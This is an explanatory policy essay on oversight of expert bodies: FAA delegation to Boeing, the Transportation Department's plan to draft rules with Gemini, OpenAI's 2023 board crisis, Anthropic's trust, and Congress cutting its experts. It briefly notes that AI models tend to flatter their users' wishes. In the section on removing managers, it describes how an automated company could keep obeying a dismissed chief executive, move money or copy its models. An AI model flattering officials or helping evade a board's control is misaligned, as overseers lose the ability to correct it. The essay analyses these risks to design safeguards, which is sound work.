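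The MAX 10, which the FAA approved in October 2026, is the first airliner to go through the Act's full requirements, according to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. It has an improved system for detecting false sensor readings, and airlines must add similar protection to every existing MAX by October 2029, more than ten years after the crashes. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, who oversees the FAA, promoted the industry it regulates while celebrating at Boeing's plant. He said the United States wanted to beat its European and Chinese rivals and told the company, "I have to allow you all to certify aircraft faster," according to Daily Sabah's *Boeing 737 Max 10 gets FAA approval, clearing way for deliveries*.

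The reform did not fix the FAA's supervision of Boeing's factories. In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new MAX in flight. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) found that Boeing let some production workers inspect their own work, and the FAA acknowledged an apparent conflict of interest. According to AIN's *DOT IG* (2024), the FAA was not using data to decide what to audit. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) also found that FAA managers had asked to expand the Boeing unit's powers without knowing that investigations into undue pressure on Boeing employees were still open.

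The FAA has been more careful about letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again. It stopped Boeing from issuing them for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) reports that its findings about production quality and Boeing's were comparable over eight months, so Boeing has again issued all of the certificates since 20 July 2026. The FAA has also kept a limit on how many MAX jets Boeing may build each month, which it raised in stages from 38 to 47 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

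Because Boeing and the FAA did the checks in alternating weeks, the FAA could compare the company's checks directly with its own, which regulators can rarely do. The test was still easy for Boeing, because it knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA was comparing the results. Similar findings could also mean that both sets of inspectors missed the same defects. Final checks on finished aircraft would not have caught the danger of MCAS, because each aircraft matched its approved design and the design itself was dangerous. According to Airways, the July decision concerns individual aircraft and does not let Boeing approve designs.

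### The case for delegation

The FAA's defenders say it has no realistic alternative. Its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate in March 2019 that doing all the certification work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Manufacturers' engineers also know their aircraft better than a visiting inspector can. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound and should continue.

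Safety also improved for decades while the FAA delegated. In the nine years before the Lion Air crash, accidents killed one passenger on US airlines' scheduled jet flights. Flying can evidently be very safe under delegation, though better engines, navigation and pilot training probably explain much of the improvement. The record is also weaker evidence about the newer arrangement, in which the company supervises its own unit. American figures leave out the MAX crashes because those happened in Indonesia and Ethiopia.

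The argument about staffing is the more persuasive one for now, but it would be much weaker if AI could do the engineering analysis. A regulator with 45 people and very capable software might recheck every safety calculation Boeing submitted, but it would still need Boeing's data. An AI system given the 2012 analysis without the simulator result might have accepted the four-second assumption, as the FAA did.

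### The plan to write rules with Gemini

The Department of Transportation has used AI for a different kind of analysis, writing rules. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department planned to draft regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and thought Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes for its part. He told colleagues "We want good enough," rather than perfect or even very good rules.

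Several alarmed employees said that writing a rule takes knowledge of the subject, the statutes and past court decisions, and that a mistake could injure or kill people. In the demonstration, Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule but appeared to lack the binding legal text. One employee thought staff would become proofreaders. Mike Horton, who had previously led the department's AI work, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules. AI has since improved so much that Horton's comparison is a poor guide to its current abilities. The objection about lost expertise holds up better, because the department had shed nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in a year, including more than 100 lawyers.

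ProPublica also learned that the department had already used AI to draft an FAA rule that was still unpublished. In July 2026 the deputy secretary, Steven Bradbury, said AI was making rulemaking faster and could help staff digest tens of thousands of comments (Washington Technology's *Transportation looks to AI to accelerate its modernization initiatives*, 2026). The department continues to issue proposals, such as one this autumn to relax lighting rules for driverless vehicles (Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*), but readers can't tell from the wording whether a person or Gemini wrote them. Speed alone doesn't show that AI was used, because Eno Center for Transportation's *Deregulatory Review* counts 80 deregulatory actions outside the FAA in the administration's first year, mostly before the Gemini demonstration.

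The department's procedures are hard to reconcile with the 30-day target. In April 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) published a rule on how it makes rules, which it expects to improve the quality of its rules. Under it, technical claims should rest on the best available evidence, the public should see the important material behind a proposal, and a quality officer must review each document for technical soundness. Other offices get 7 days to comment on a draft and the drafters get 14 days to respond, which leaves nine of the 30 days for gathering evidence, estimating costs and writing. A task force that meets about once a month must also approve most new projects, although its chair, normally the deputy secretary, can waive that step.

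Faster drafting also leaves less time to check each draft unless the department hires more reviewers. A quality officer with 160 hours a month could spend 40 hours on each of four drafts, but only ten on each of 16. Zerzan spoke of "flooding the zone", and the department's own reviewers would be among the first to be overloaded.

### Reasons that no official formed

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency must generally publish a proposed rule, consider comments and explain its final decision. Courts can strike down a rule as "arbitrary" and "capricious" if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. Ascher (2026) argues in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* that rules drafted carelessly with AI will contain such errors and that courts will strike them down.

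The Supreme Court set out its test for agencies' explanations in 1983, after the transport department had cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Carmakers planned to use belts that owners could detach, so the department decided that the rule might do little good. The Court rejected this explanation, partly because the department had never considered requiring airbags alone. An AI model asked to justify the same decision today would mention that option and give reasons for rejecting it. The decision might then survive in court even though nobody at the department had considered the option.

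Using AI to write the explanation for a rule may matter, even though transportation secretaries seldom write the explanations they sign. A sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, and courts usually judge the published explanation without asking what was in an official's mind. But the duty to give reasons also makes bad rules harder to issue. When lawyers and engineers can't find an honest argument for a rule, they tell their superiors, who may change it or drop it. A model that can write a respectable defence of almost anything removes that obstacle, as it can for judges. Officials who worked out a reason themselves can also say what evidence would change their minds.

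In 2025 two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, helped to cancel more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million. They pasted grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), according to *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026). One official testified that he had not defined the term and didn't know how ChatGPT understood it, the Miami Herald reports. The government argued that the exchange had not tainted the final decisions, but in May 2026 a court held that ChatGPT's classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

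Officials therefore can't escape responsibility by blaming the software. McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, ruled that the cancellations violated rights to free speech and equal protection and that DOGE had no authority to make them. But the ruling does not settle whether a sensible reason would satisfy the Administrative Procedure Act if no official had formed it. Ascher thinks there are reasonable arguments that it would not, but no court has tested them.

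The grant recipients could make their case because the prompts and answers had survived. The U.S. Department of Transportation's (2026) AI policy, dated 26 August, requires a qualified employee to review and validate AI results used in a final document. It also requires the department's AI systems to destroy prompts and outputs after seven days. Staff must first copy anything that counts as an official record, so some evidence should survive, but how much depends on what each employee decides to save. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because internal documents showed that the official reason was contrived. A similar challenge to an AI-drafted rule would be much harder if the revealing prompt had been destroyed before anyone outside the department knew about the rule.

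### When the comments are machine-written too

Public comments are meant to give an agency facts it has missed, but machines have been able to imitate them for years. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fake, including millions from a college student using simple software and 8.5 million from a campaign funded by broadband companies. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, submitted 1,001 machine-written comments on a Medicaid proposal in Idaho, more than half of the total. People he surveyed could not tell them from human comments. He then told the officials, who removed them.

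Copies of the same comment don't matter much legally, because an agency has to answer each argument regardless of how many people make it. The greater danger is thousands of comments that each make a different, plausible technical point. Reading 20,000 comments at ten minutes each would take one person about 83 working weeks. AI makes the flood of comments Wagner describes much easier to produce, but also easier to read, so the agency could end up better off.

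The agency would be better off only if its software found the few comments that mattered. If one of the 20,000 comments came from a mechanic who had seen a particular valve stick in cold weather, a summary that grouped it with 600 general complaints about cost would lose that detail, and nobody at the agency would know. Commenters could also learn which phrasing the software treats as important. For small rules, an official should read every comment. The driverless-lighting proposal had drawn about 30 comments by 2 November, few enough to read in an afternoon.

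The risk grows if one system handles every stage. In *Trump’s AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process*, Skerry describes SweetREX, a tool that a DOGE associate developed to find regulations to cut, draft the proposal, analyse the comments and write the final rule. It is unclear whether any agency has used it. If such a tool based its proposal on a mistaken assumption, the same assumption could lead it to dismiss the comments that pointed out the mistake.

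### Two kinds of dependence

Boeing's unit has a conflict of interest, because Boeing pays its members and gains when they approve a design. Google has no comparable stake in most transport rules, although its parent company controls Waymo, whose driverless cars the department regulates. A more general concern is that AI models tend to defer to their users, so a draft will usually reflect the wishes of the official who wrote the prompt. An earlier ProPublica investigation found 32 political appointees at the department with ties to transport and related industries. In one pipeline proposal, the agency quoted wording that trade associations had suggested and said it agreed with it. Some industry experience is useful in technical work, and the department rejected the suggestion that it was neglecting safety. Still, AI could make industry influence harder to see, because if somebody put an association's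 text in the prompt, a draft in Gemini's words would show no trace of it.

Outsiders can check a proposed rule more easily than an aircraft design. Anyone can read the proposal, and companies, unions and bereaved families can challenge it before it takes effect. Boeing's safety analysis of MCAS was confidential, so pilots who might have objected to its reliance on a single sensor didn't know that MCAS existed. But an aircraft's software is eventually tested in flight. If the department weakens a truck-safety rule, the extra deaths may be scattered over thousands of crashes and many years, with no single event to reveal the mistake.

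The FAA could take back the final inspections in 2019 because it still had inspectors who knew how to do them. Taking back the design analysis for the whole MAX would have required thousands of engineers it had never employed. The Department of Transportation is still better able to take back the writing of its rules, because people who wrote them without AI only a year ago still work there. That advantage will shrink as they retire or spend their time correcting Gemini's drafts.

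### Designs that keep the agency able to judge

A regulator needs enough engineers, simulators and computing power to repeat the tests that matter. Checking a random sample works well when errors are common, as they were in Robodebt, but not when one bad design among many can kill hundreds of people. If the FAA had rechecked nine of the MAX's 91 certification plans at random, it would have had about a 10 percent chance of including any one dangerous plan. It would do better to check the systems that can bring down an aircraft, and recheck them whenever the manufacturer changes them. The 2020 Act's disclosure rules help with that, but someone at the FAA has to be able to use what companies disclose. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT AI Strategy Part III Compliance Plan* (2025) reports a gap in the department's core technical capabilities, so the department may also struggle to test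 the AI systems it is adopting.

Using one supplier's model to draft a rule and another's to review it could also help, although different models can make the same mistakes. The reviewing model should be told to look for objections, and the people who wrote the proposal should not control its instructions. An inspector general or a scientific advisory body could run the review and publish it beside the proposal. If the general counsel's office chose both suppliers and wrote both prompts, the second model would add expense but little independent review.

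Publishing the prompts, the documents given to the model and its main drafts would let outsiders see whether the department had asked for an honest analysis or for a defence of a decision it had already made. At present, people have to sue to find out. Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, has taken four federal agencies to court for records of how they used AI to dismantle regulations. Officials would reasonably object that they need privacy to consider bad ideas before rejecting them. Releasing the records only when the department publishes a proposal would protect most of that early thinking. Some officials would respond to publication by writing bland prompts and giving the real instructions aloud.

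Officials should also write down their own reasons before anyone asks a model for a draft. The April 2026 rule already calls for a request at the start of each project that states the problem and the legal authority for acting. The department could add the main alternatives and the evidence that would change its decision, and publish the request with the proposal. This would be a stronger safeguard than a signature at the end, which Robodebt showed to be weak. An official could still have AI write the request, but a named person would have to defend it without the model at a public hearing, before engineers and accident victims' families.

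## OpenAI's board: formal control and the staff's power to leave

The public can vote out the politicians responsible for a transport department, but it has no vote over a company, even one whose products affect everybody. Some AI companies have therefore given people with a public mission formal control over their managers. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most work) benefits all of humanity. It added a business in 2019 to raise money, and the nonprofit's board controlled that business. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but within five days it agreed to take him back because nearly all the staff had threatened to leave.

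### The dismissal

The nonprofit had no shareholders. Its directors chose their own successors, and a majority of them could dismiss the chief executive without asking any investor. Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI. They were Altman, the president, Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, came from outside the company.

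These four had come to distrust Altman. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, gives one reason. Altman told the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three contentious enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman was leaving because he had not been "consistently candid" with it (quoted in *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI*, 2023).

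*The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* describes how the board briefed Microsoft, which had a 49 percent stake in the business, just after telling Altman he was dismissed. The board did not notify other investors, and OpenAI's managers learned of the dismissal from the public announcement. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned that day. On Sunday the board hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Microsoft then hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team.

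OpenAI's staff told the board in a letter that it was "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", according to SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis*. The signatories said they might follow Altman to Microsoft, which had promised jobs for all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, unless the directors resigned. 9to5Mac reported that the number of signatures had risen from 490 to 667. More than 90 percent of the staff eventually signed, including Sutskever, who had helped to dismiss Altman. More than 100 customers contacted OpenAI's rivals, according to a report cited in CRN's *7 Things To Know About OpenAI’s Turmoil*.

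Late on 21 November the board gave in, and Altman returned as chief executive. Of the four directors, only D'Angelo stayed, and two new members joined him. A law firm hired by the new board concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman then rejoined the board.

### Why legal control was not enough

The board had the power to dismiss Altman, but it needed staff to train models, serve customers and take orders from his successor, and they refused. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) quoted a warning that without its leading people OpenAI would be "a shell of what it once was".

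A charity's directors could in principle have accepted the company's destruction. The staff's letter complained that the directors had told executives this could be "consistent with the mission". But Microsoft's offer to hire the staff meant that letting the company collapse would have achieved almost nothing. The same people would have carried on the same work at Microsoft, which had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology, and the nonprofit would have controlled none of it.

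Soldiers' reluctance in Seoul helped protect an elected legislature, but at OpenAI the same kind of leverage defeated the board, which was responsible for the public mission. Many of the staff had money at stake because they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. They also had good reasons to distrust the board, which would not explain the dismissal in any detail. So it is hard to say whether the staff overturned a justified dismissal or corrected a bad one.

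If OpenAI had not needed its staff, their threat to leave would have had no force. The board would have kept the models, the data and the customers, and Shear could have run the company. In this respect, human obsolescence could strengthen a formal check like the board's, which one would not expect from Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

But in an automated company, the board would also have known much less. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo about Altman, and that most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The board had therefore got much of its evidence from staff, whose threat to leave then defeated it. The chief executive of an automated company might have no colleagues to save such messages, and might also be the only person able to instruct the AI systems. Dismissing the chief executive would then achieve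 little until the board got control of those systems.

### OpenAI's structure since 2025

OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a review that lasted more than a year, and California's attorney general conducted another. OpenAI changed its plan, and in October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns.

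The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*. Fortune (2025) puts Microsoft's stake at 27 percent. The foundation controls the company through a separate right to appoint and remove all of its directors, so it could keep control even if its percentage fell. The attorneys general agreed not to object on several conditions, which Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* and *The end of OpenAI’s nonprofit era* set out:

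- On safety and security, the company's directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders".
- The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, even one that falls within OpenAI's own risk limits.
- The foundation has access to the company's models, staff and advanced research.
- Foundation directors report to the attorneys general twice a year, and senior people from the company do so every quarter.
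- The attorneys general get 21 days' notice before anyone restricts the foundation's rights, and can go to court if OpenAI breaks the conditions.

The access to information is an improvement on 2023, and the attorneys general don't depend on OpenAI's staff or money. However, Transformer notes that the two boards were almost identical when the restructuring took effect, and that the foundation's directors largely deferred to Altman. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that at least two foundation directors had to be off the company's board within a year. That deadline passed in October 2026. Two directors can object, but the others can outvote them. In the same article, Robert Weissman calls the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there is no evidence that it ever imposed its values on the business. The board's failure in 2023 gives his view some support.

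The foundation also has a large financial interest in the company's growth. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation will receive significant extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If its safety committee blocked a profitable model, the foundation's own assets could lose value.

OpenAI may also list on the stock market. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) predicted that OpenAI's filing would become public before Anthropic priced its own shares. The foundation would still elect OpenAI's directors unless it gave up that right, but new shareholders would add to the pressure for profit.

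### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gives its public-interest role to people who have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees. The company's board chose the first five, and the trustees have since chosen their own successors for one-year terms. The trust holds a single share, which earns no money but lets the trustees elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves and can only change the directors who have that power.

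Directors appointed by the trust first became a majority in April 2026, according to Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, but one of them resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found the seat still empty in October. During those months, although the trust had the right to a majority, the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Amodei could break a tie.

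Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), one special share, held jointly by the seven founders, carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters. That vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose, so the founders decide those seats whenever most of them agree. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Amazon and Google together own 28 percent of the company and have no vote on general matters. Investors therefore have little formal power over Anthropic, though a falling share price would make it harder to raise money and to keep staff who are paid partly in shares.

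The founders also have some control over one of the trust's four seats. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that director, and that the founders are expected to control the committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on the committee under an exemption from the usual listing rules. In a dispute with the founders, the trust could replace three directors freely but would need a fourth vote to win.

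Shareholders may be able to change the trust without the trustees' agreement. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) says that trustees and shareholders can amend it together, but a supermajority of shareholders can also do so alone. The required majority grows over time. The article calls this a failsafe, which is sensible for an untested design, but it also lets investors bypass the trustees. loops found no such override in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October, so outsiders could not see how large the majority had to be. If the founders' shares count towards that majority, the founders could block an attempt to weaken the trust, or supply most of the votes for one.

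Once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days, the company waits a further 450 days before taking back the founders' share, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Ordinary shareholders would then elect the directors whom the trust does not choose.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic employees other than the founders get a separate class of shares, which votes only on certain protections. This turns a little of the leverage that OpenAI's staff used in 2023 into a formal right. But if a company replaced most of its employees, it would also, in effect, choose who was left to vote.

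### Denmark's foundation-owned companies

Denmark has much longer experience of companies controlled by owners with a purpose other than profit. An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that has no owners of its own and controls a business, usually because the founder gave it the shares. Such foundations control Carlsberg, the shipping group Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk.

In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that Danish companies owned by foundations replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. Thomsen and Caspar Rose had reported in 2004 that listed companies with foundation owners performed at least as well as others. These results weaken the objection that a company needs profit-seeking owners to stay efficient. But founders tend to give away businesses that are already successful,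 so foundation ownership may not be why these companies survive longer. A company can also be old and profitable without serving the public well.

Comparing foundations with one another avoids part of that problem. Henry Hansmann and Thomsen studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies between 2003 and 2008 and found that companies were more profitable when they had more "managerial distance", roughly the degree of separation between the foundation and the company's management. This is only a correlation, and it concerns profit, but it suggests that a foundation judges a business better when different people run the two. If so, OpenAI's overlapping boards are a disadvantage.

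The case of Novo Nordisk in 2025 shows that a foundation can replace the board of a company it controls. Novo Nordisk's foundation owns about 28 percent of the capital but has about 77 percent of the votes. The company had lost ground to Eli Lilly in obesity drugs, and the foundation wanted a more thorough change of directors than the board did. In October the chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors announced that they would leave. Shareholders elected their replacements in November, including the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, as the company's new chair.

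The foundation had advantages that OpenAI's board lacked. Sørensen had run Novo Nordisk for 16 years, and no rival was offering jobs to the company's entire staff. The dispute was about commercial results, so it doesn't show that a foundation would give up profit for the public's sake. Sørensen now chairs both the foundation and the company's board, which will make it harder for the foundation to judge the company's future mistakes independently.

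Danish law lets employees elect some directors if a company has averaged at least 35 staff over three years. Novo Nordisk's employee directors kept their seats when the others left. A company that automated most of its work could fall below the threshold and lose the inside knowledge that employee directors bring.

### What the law asks of directors

Delaware law, under which both OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, still requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person, meaning a human being. Directors may delegate work, but they remain responsible for overseeing the company and must approve some decisions themselves, such as mergers. The rules are looser for other kinds of firm. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that an American limited liability company could adopt an agreement that bound it to follow software and then continue without any human members. Other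 scholars doubt that courts would accept this.

Directors have a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before deciding. In 1985 Delaware's Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, grossly negligent. They had approved its sale at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and without seeing any documents. Delaware has since let its companies protect directors from paying damages for this kind of carelessness, and most large ones do.

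Directors must also make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to them, and must respond to its warnings. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell killed three people, the court allowed a lawsuit to proceed in 2019 because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. Boeing's directors settled a similar case over the 737 MAX in 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

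An automated company could easily satisfy these duties on paper. Its AI could monitor every safety record and give each director a clear summary before every meeting, which is far more than Blue Bell's board allegedly received. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. It's uncertain whether this protection would cover a report for which no person was responsible.

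The harder problem is that the same AI might run the factory, describe its performance and recommend what to do. If it mistook a contamination warning for a sensor fault, the warning would never reach the board, but the directors would still have complete papers showing that they had been diligent. Shareholders who sued would find it hard to prove bad faith. A 2025 change to Delaware law generally limits the records they can inspect before suing to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, which here would repeat the AI's mistake.

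A board could reduce this risk by employing a few analysts of its own, with a different AI system and direct access to the original records. They should report to directors who don't work for the company, and managers should not set their budget. Customers, suppliers and neighbours would also need a way to write to those directors without the company's software sorting the messages first. These arrangements would cost money every year, and a board that saw only reassuring reports would be tempted to cut them.

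### Shareholders, lawsuits, insurers and lenders

Shareholders can restrain managers even in a company with no employees, because they can vote to change the board. Other shareholders lose that power when the founders hold most of the votes, as at Anthropic. Investors who do have votes may use them to resist a costly safety measure. The purpose of a public benefit corporation is also hard for outsiders to enforce. If the corporation is a listed Delaware company, only shareholders who own at least 2 percent of the shares, or $2 million worth if that is less, can sue over how the directors have balanced that purpose against other interests. The $2 million threshold meant about 24,000 shares at Anthropic's offer price of $83.

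Liability for damage works poorly when the company couldn't pay for the damage. Suppose a firm with $50 million in assets can spend $2 million on a safeguard that removes a 1 percent chance of a $1 billion disaster. The safeguard is worth $10 million to society. But the firm can lose only its $50 million, so its own expected loss is $500,000, and it saves money by not buying the safeguard. An automated firm could easily be in this position if it rented its machines and paid out its profits each year.

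Compulsory insurance could correct that. An insurer covering the full $1 billion would charge at least $10 million for the risk, and the firm would gain by buying the safeguard if it lowered the premium. But this works only if insurers can inspect the systems and are willing to cover them. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies.

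Lenders and suppliers may gain influence as employees lose it. Zinner reports that Anthropic had about $70.7 billion in contractual commitments falling due in the 12 months after September 2026. Its suppliers have rights over when it can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent, although Zinner cautions that this doesn't show they have used those rights to pressure the company. Suppliers can threaten to withhold computing power, much as OpenAI's staff threatened to withhold their labour. But a supplier mainly wants the company to pay its bills, so it may object to a pause in releases that the public would welcome.

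### Removing managers who control the machines

A body that oversees an automated company must be able to replace the company's managers, get facts that the managers have not selected, and act when they refuse to cooperate. The three arrangements differ most on the first two abilities.

| Body | Power over the company's board | Source of information | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints and removes every director | Access to models, staff and research | Nearly the same people sat on both boards in 2025 |
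| Anthropic's trust | Elects four of seven directors, one of them only with a committee's consent | Advance notice of certain major actions | May lack a majority in a dispute with the founders |
| Novo Nordisk's foundation | Has about 77 percent of the votes | Its chair also chairs the company | Its chair would be judging his own decisions |

OpenAI's foundation has the strongest rights, and would use them more credibly if most of its directors had no role in the company. Anthropic's trustees are more independent, but they need to be able to appoint and remove the holders of all four of their seats without the founders' consent. They would also benefit from a right to inspect the company's systems, because advance notice helps only if managers recognise an action as important and report it.

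Even full control of the board might not be enough to control the company's AI. If trustees replaced the directors and the new board dismissed the chief executive, he could still tell the AI to ignore the board if he kept his administrator access. A court could order him to hand over control, but an automated company could act fast enough to transfer money or copy its models before the hearing. OpenAI's employees chose whom to follow in 2023, whereas an automated company would follow whoever its systems recognised as authorised.

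The oversight body should therefore arrange in advance for someone outside management to transfer that access after a valid vote. The cloud provider could do it, but Amazon and Google both sell computing to Anthropic and own large stakes in it, so an independent custodian would be safer. The transfer should require two custodians, since one acting alone could take over the company. The board also needs an interim chief executive who has agreed to serve, and it should rehearse the handover every year by letting that person run the company for a day.

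## US legislatures that cut their own experts

A legislature, like a company's board, supervises people who know more about their work than it does. The US Congress once paid for substantial independent advice on science and technology, then cut much of it. American states also vary widely in how much help they give their legislators, and this variation offers some evidence of who gains influence when a legislature has few experts.

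### What Congress gave up in 1995

In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that congressional committees too often took expert advice from the scientists who would spend the money. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to get its own advice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the agency studied the likely effects of new technology without recommending what Congress should do. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw it, and federal departments had to give it information on request. In just over two decades it produced about 750 assessments and shorter papers.

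AIP's *On the Edge* (1995) reports that OTA had 190 employees and a budget of $21.97 million by 1995. That was about $41,000 for each member of Congress. The staff figure probably includes contractors, because the law capped employees at 143.

Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 after promising to shrink its staff. Critics said that OTA duplicated other agencies' work and took 18 months or more to produce a report. Some conservatives also thought it was biased, particularly after a 1984 paper cast doubt on President Reagan's planned missile shield. The House voted to move OTA's work to the Congressional Research Service with $15 million, but negotiators from the two chambers agreed to close the office instead. COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reports that a Senate attempt to save OTA failed by 54 votes to 45.

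The House also cut its committee staff from 2,001 to 1,317 in a single year (Vincent and Rybicki, 1996, *Committee Numbers, Sizes, Assignments, and Staff*). Committee staff specialise in one area of policy, so they are usually the people best able to question an agency about it. *House of Representatives Staff Levels* (Petersen, 2021) found that the House had slightly more staff in 2021 than in 1977, but that staff had shifted from committees to members' personal offices, where they spend much of their time answering constituents.

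The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gradually took over some of OTA's work. It published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and April 2020. OTA had produced 750 publications, but many were short papers, so comparing the totals exaggerates the gap. In 2019 GAO set up a science and technology team of 49 people and planned to expand it to as many as 140.

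GAO has since come under pressure too. It avoided a proposed 40 percent budget cut but lost almost 200 employees, according to FedScoop's *GAO's IT division has been 'hard hit' by departures*. GAO requested funding for 3,210 employees in fiscal year 2027, 10.2 percent fewer than it had at the end of 2024. Heller's (2026) *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* reports that a November 2026 bill would raise its funding by nearly 6 percent.

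Nobody has shown that Congress wrote worse laws because it closed OTA. Party leaders took power from committee chairs in the same year, so the effects would be hard to separate. State legislatures allow better comparisons.

### Lobbying as free help

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if they are trying to buy votes or change minds. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) explains this pattern as free help for allies. Legislators care about more issues than they have the time and staff to pursue, and a lobbyist who specialises in one issue can supply research, a draft bill and news of what other legislators are planning.

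Suppose a legislator's office has 100 hours a month and spends 20 of them on farm policy. A farm lobbyist then saves it 20 hours of research, which gives it the equivalent of 120 hours. If the legislator keeps the same priorities, the office will spend 24 of those hours on farm policy, four more than before. The same help would add 16 hours of work on farm policy in an ally's office that already spends 80 percent of its time on the subject.

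The lobbyist can do even better by offering an hour of help for each hour the office puts in. If the first legislator still spends 20 hours on farm policy, the issue now gets 40 hours of work. Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying works like this, because help has no effect unless the legislator uses it.

In this account, lobbying can work without anyone taking a bribe or changing a vote. Even public-interest groups with no money for campaigns can offer the same help. Hall and Miler (2008) extend the theory to the supervision of government agencies, for which few legislators have time. Lobbyists can therefore strengthen a weak legislature against the executive, but they choose which agency decisions it challenges.

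### Which states copy business's bills

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) provides this help on a large scale. Companies and state legislators meet in its task forces to approve model bills, which the legislators can introduce in their own states. When Hertel-Fernandez (2014) studied the group in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, companies paid between $7,000 and $25,000 a year to belong, and legislators paid $50.

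Hertel-Fernandez obtained an internal ALEC list of 231 enactments of its bills in 1995. He combined it with a survey of state legislators from the same year and compared 49 states. One version of his model is:

expected number of bills = exp(constant + 4.69*R* − 1.63*P* + 0.74*B* − 0.023*L*)

*R* measures the time legislators spent on campaigning, casework and other non-policy work relative to the time they spent on policy. *P* is an index of professionalism that combines legislators' pay, spending on legislative resources and session length. *B* is the share of legislators who counted business among their strongest supporters minus the share who counted labour unions, and *L* measures how liberal the state government was. If *R* rises by 0.1 and the other variables stay the same, the expected number of ALEC bills rises by about 60 percent, since exp(0.469) is 1.6.

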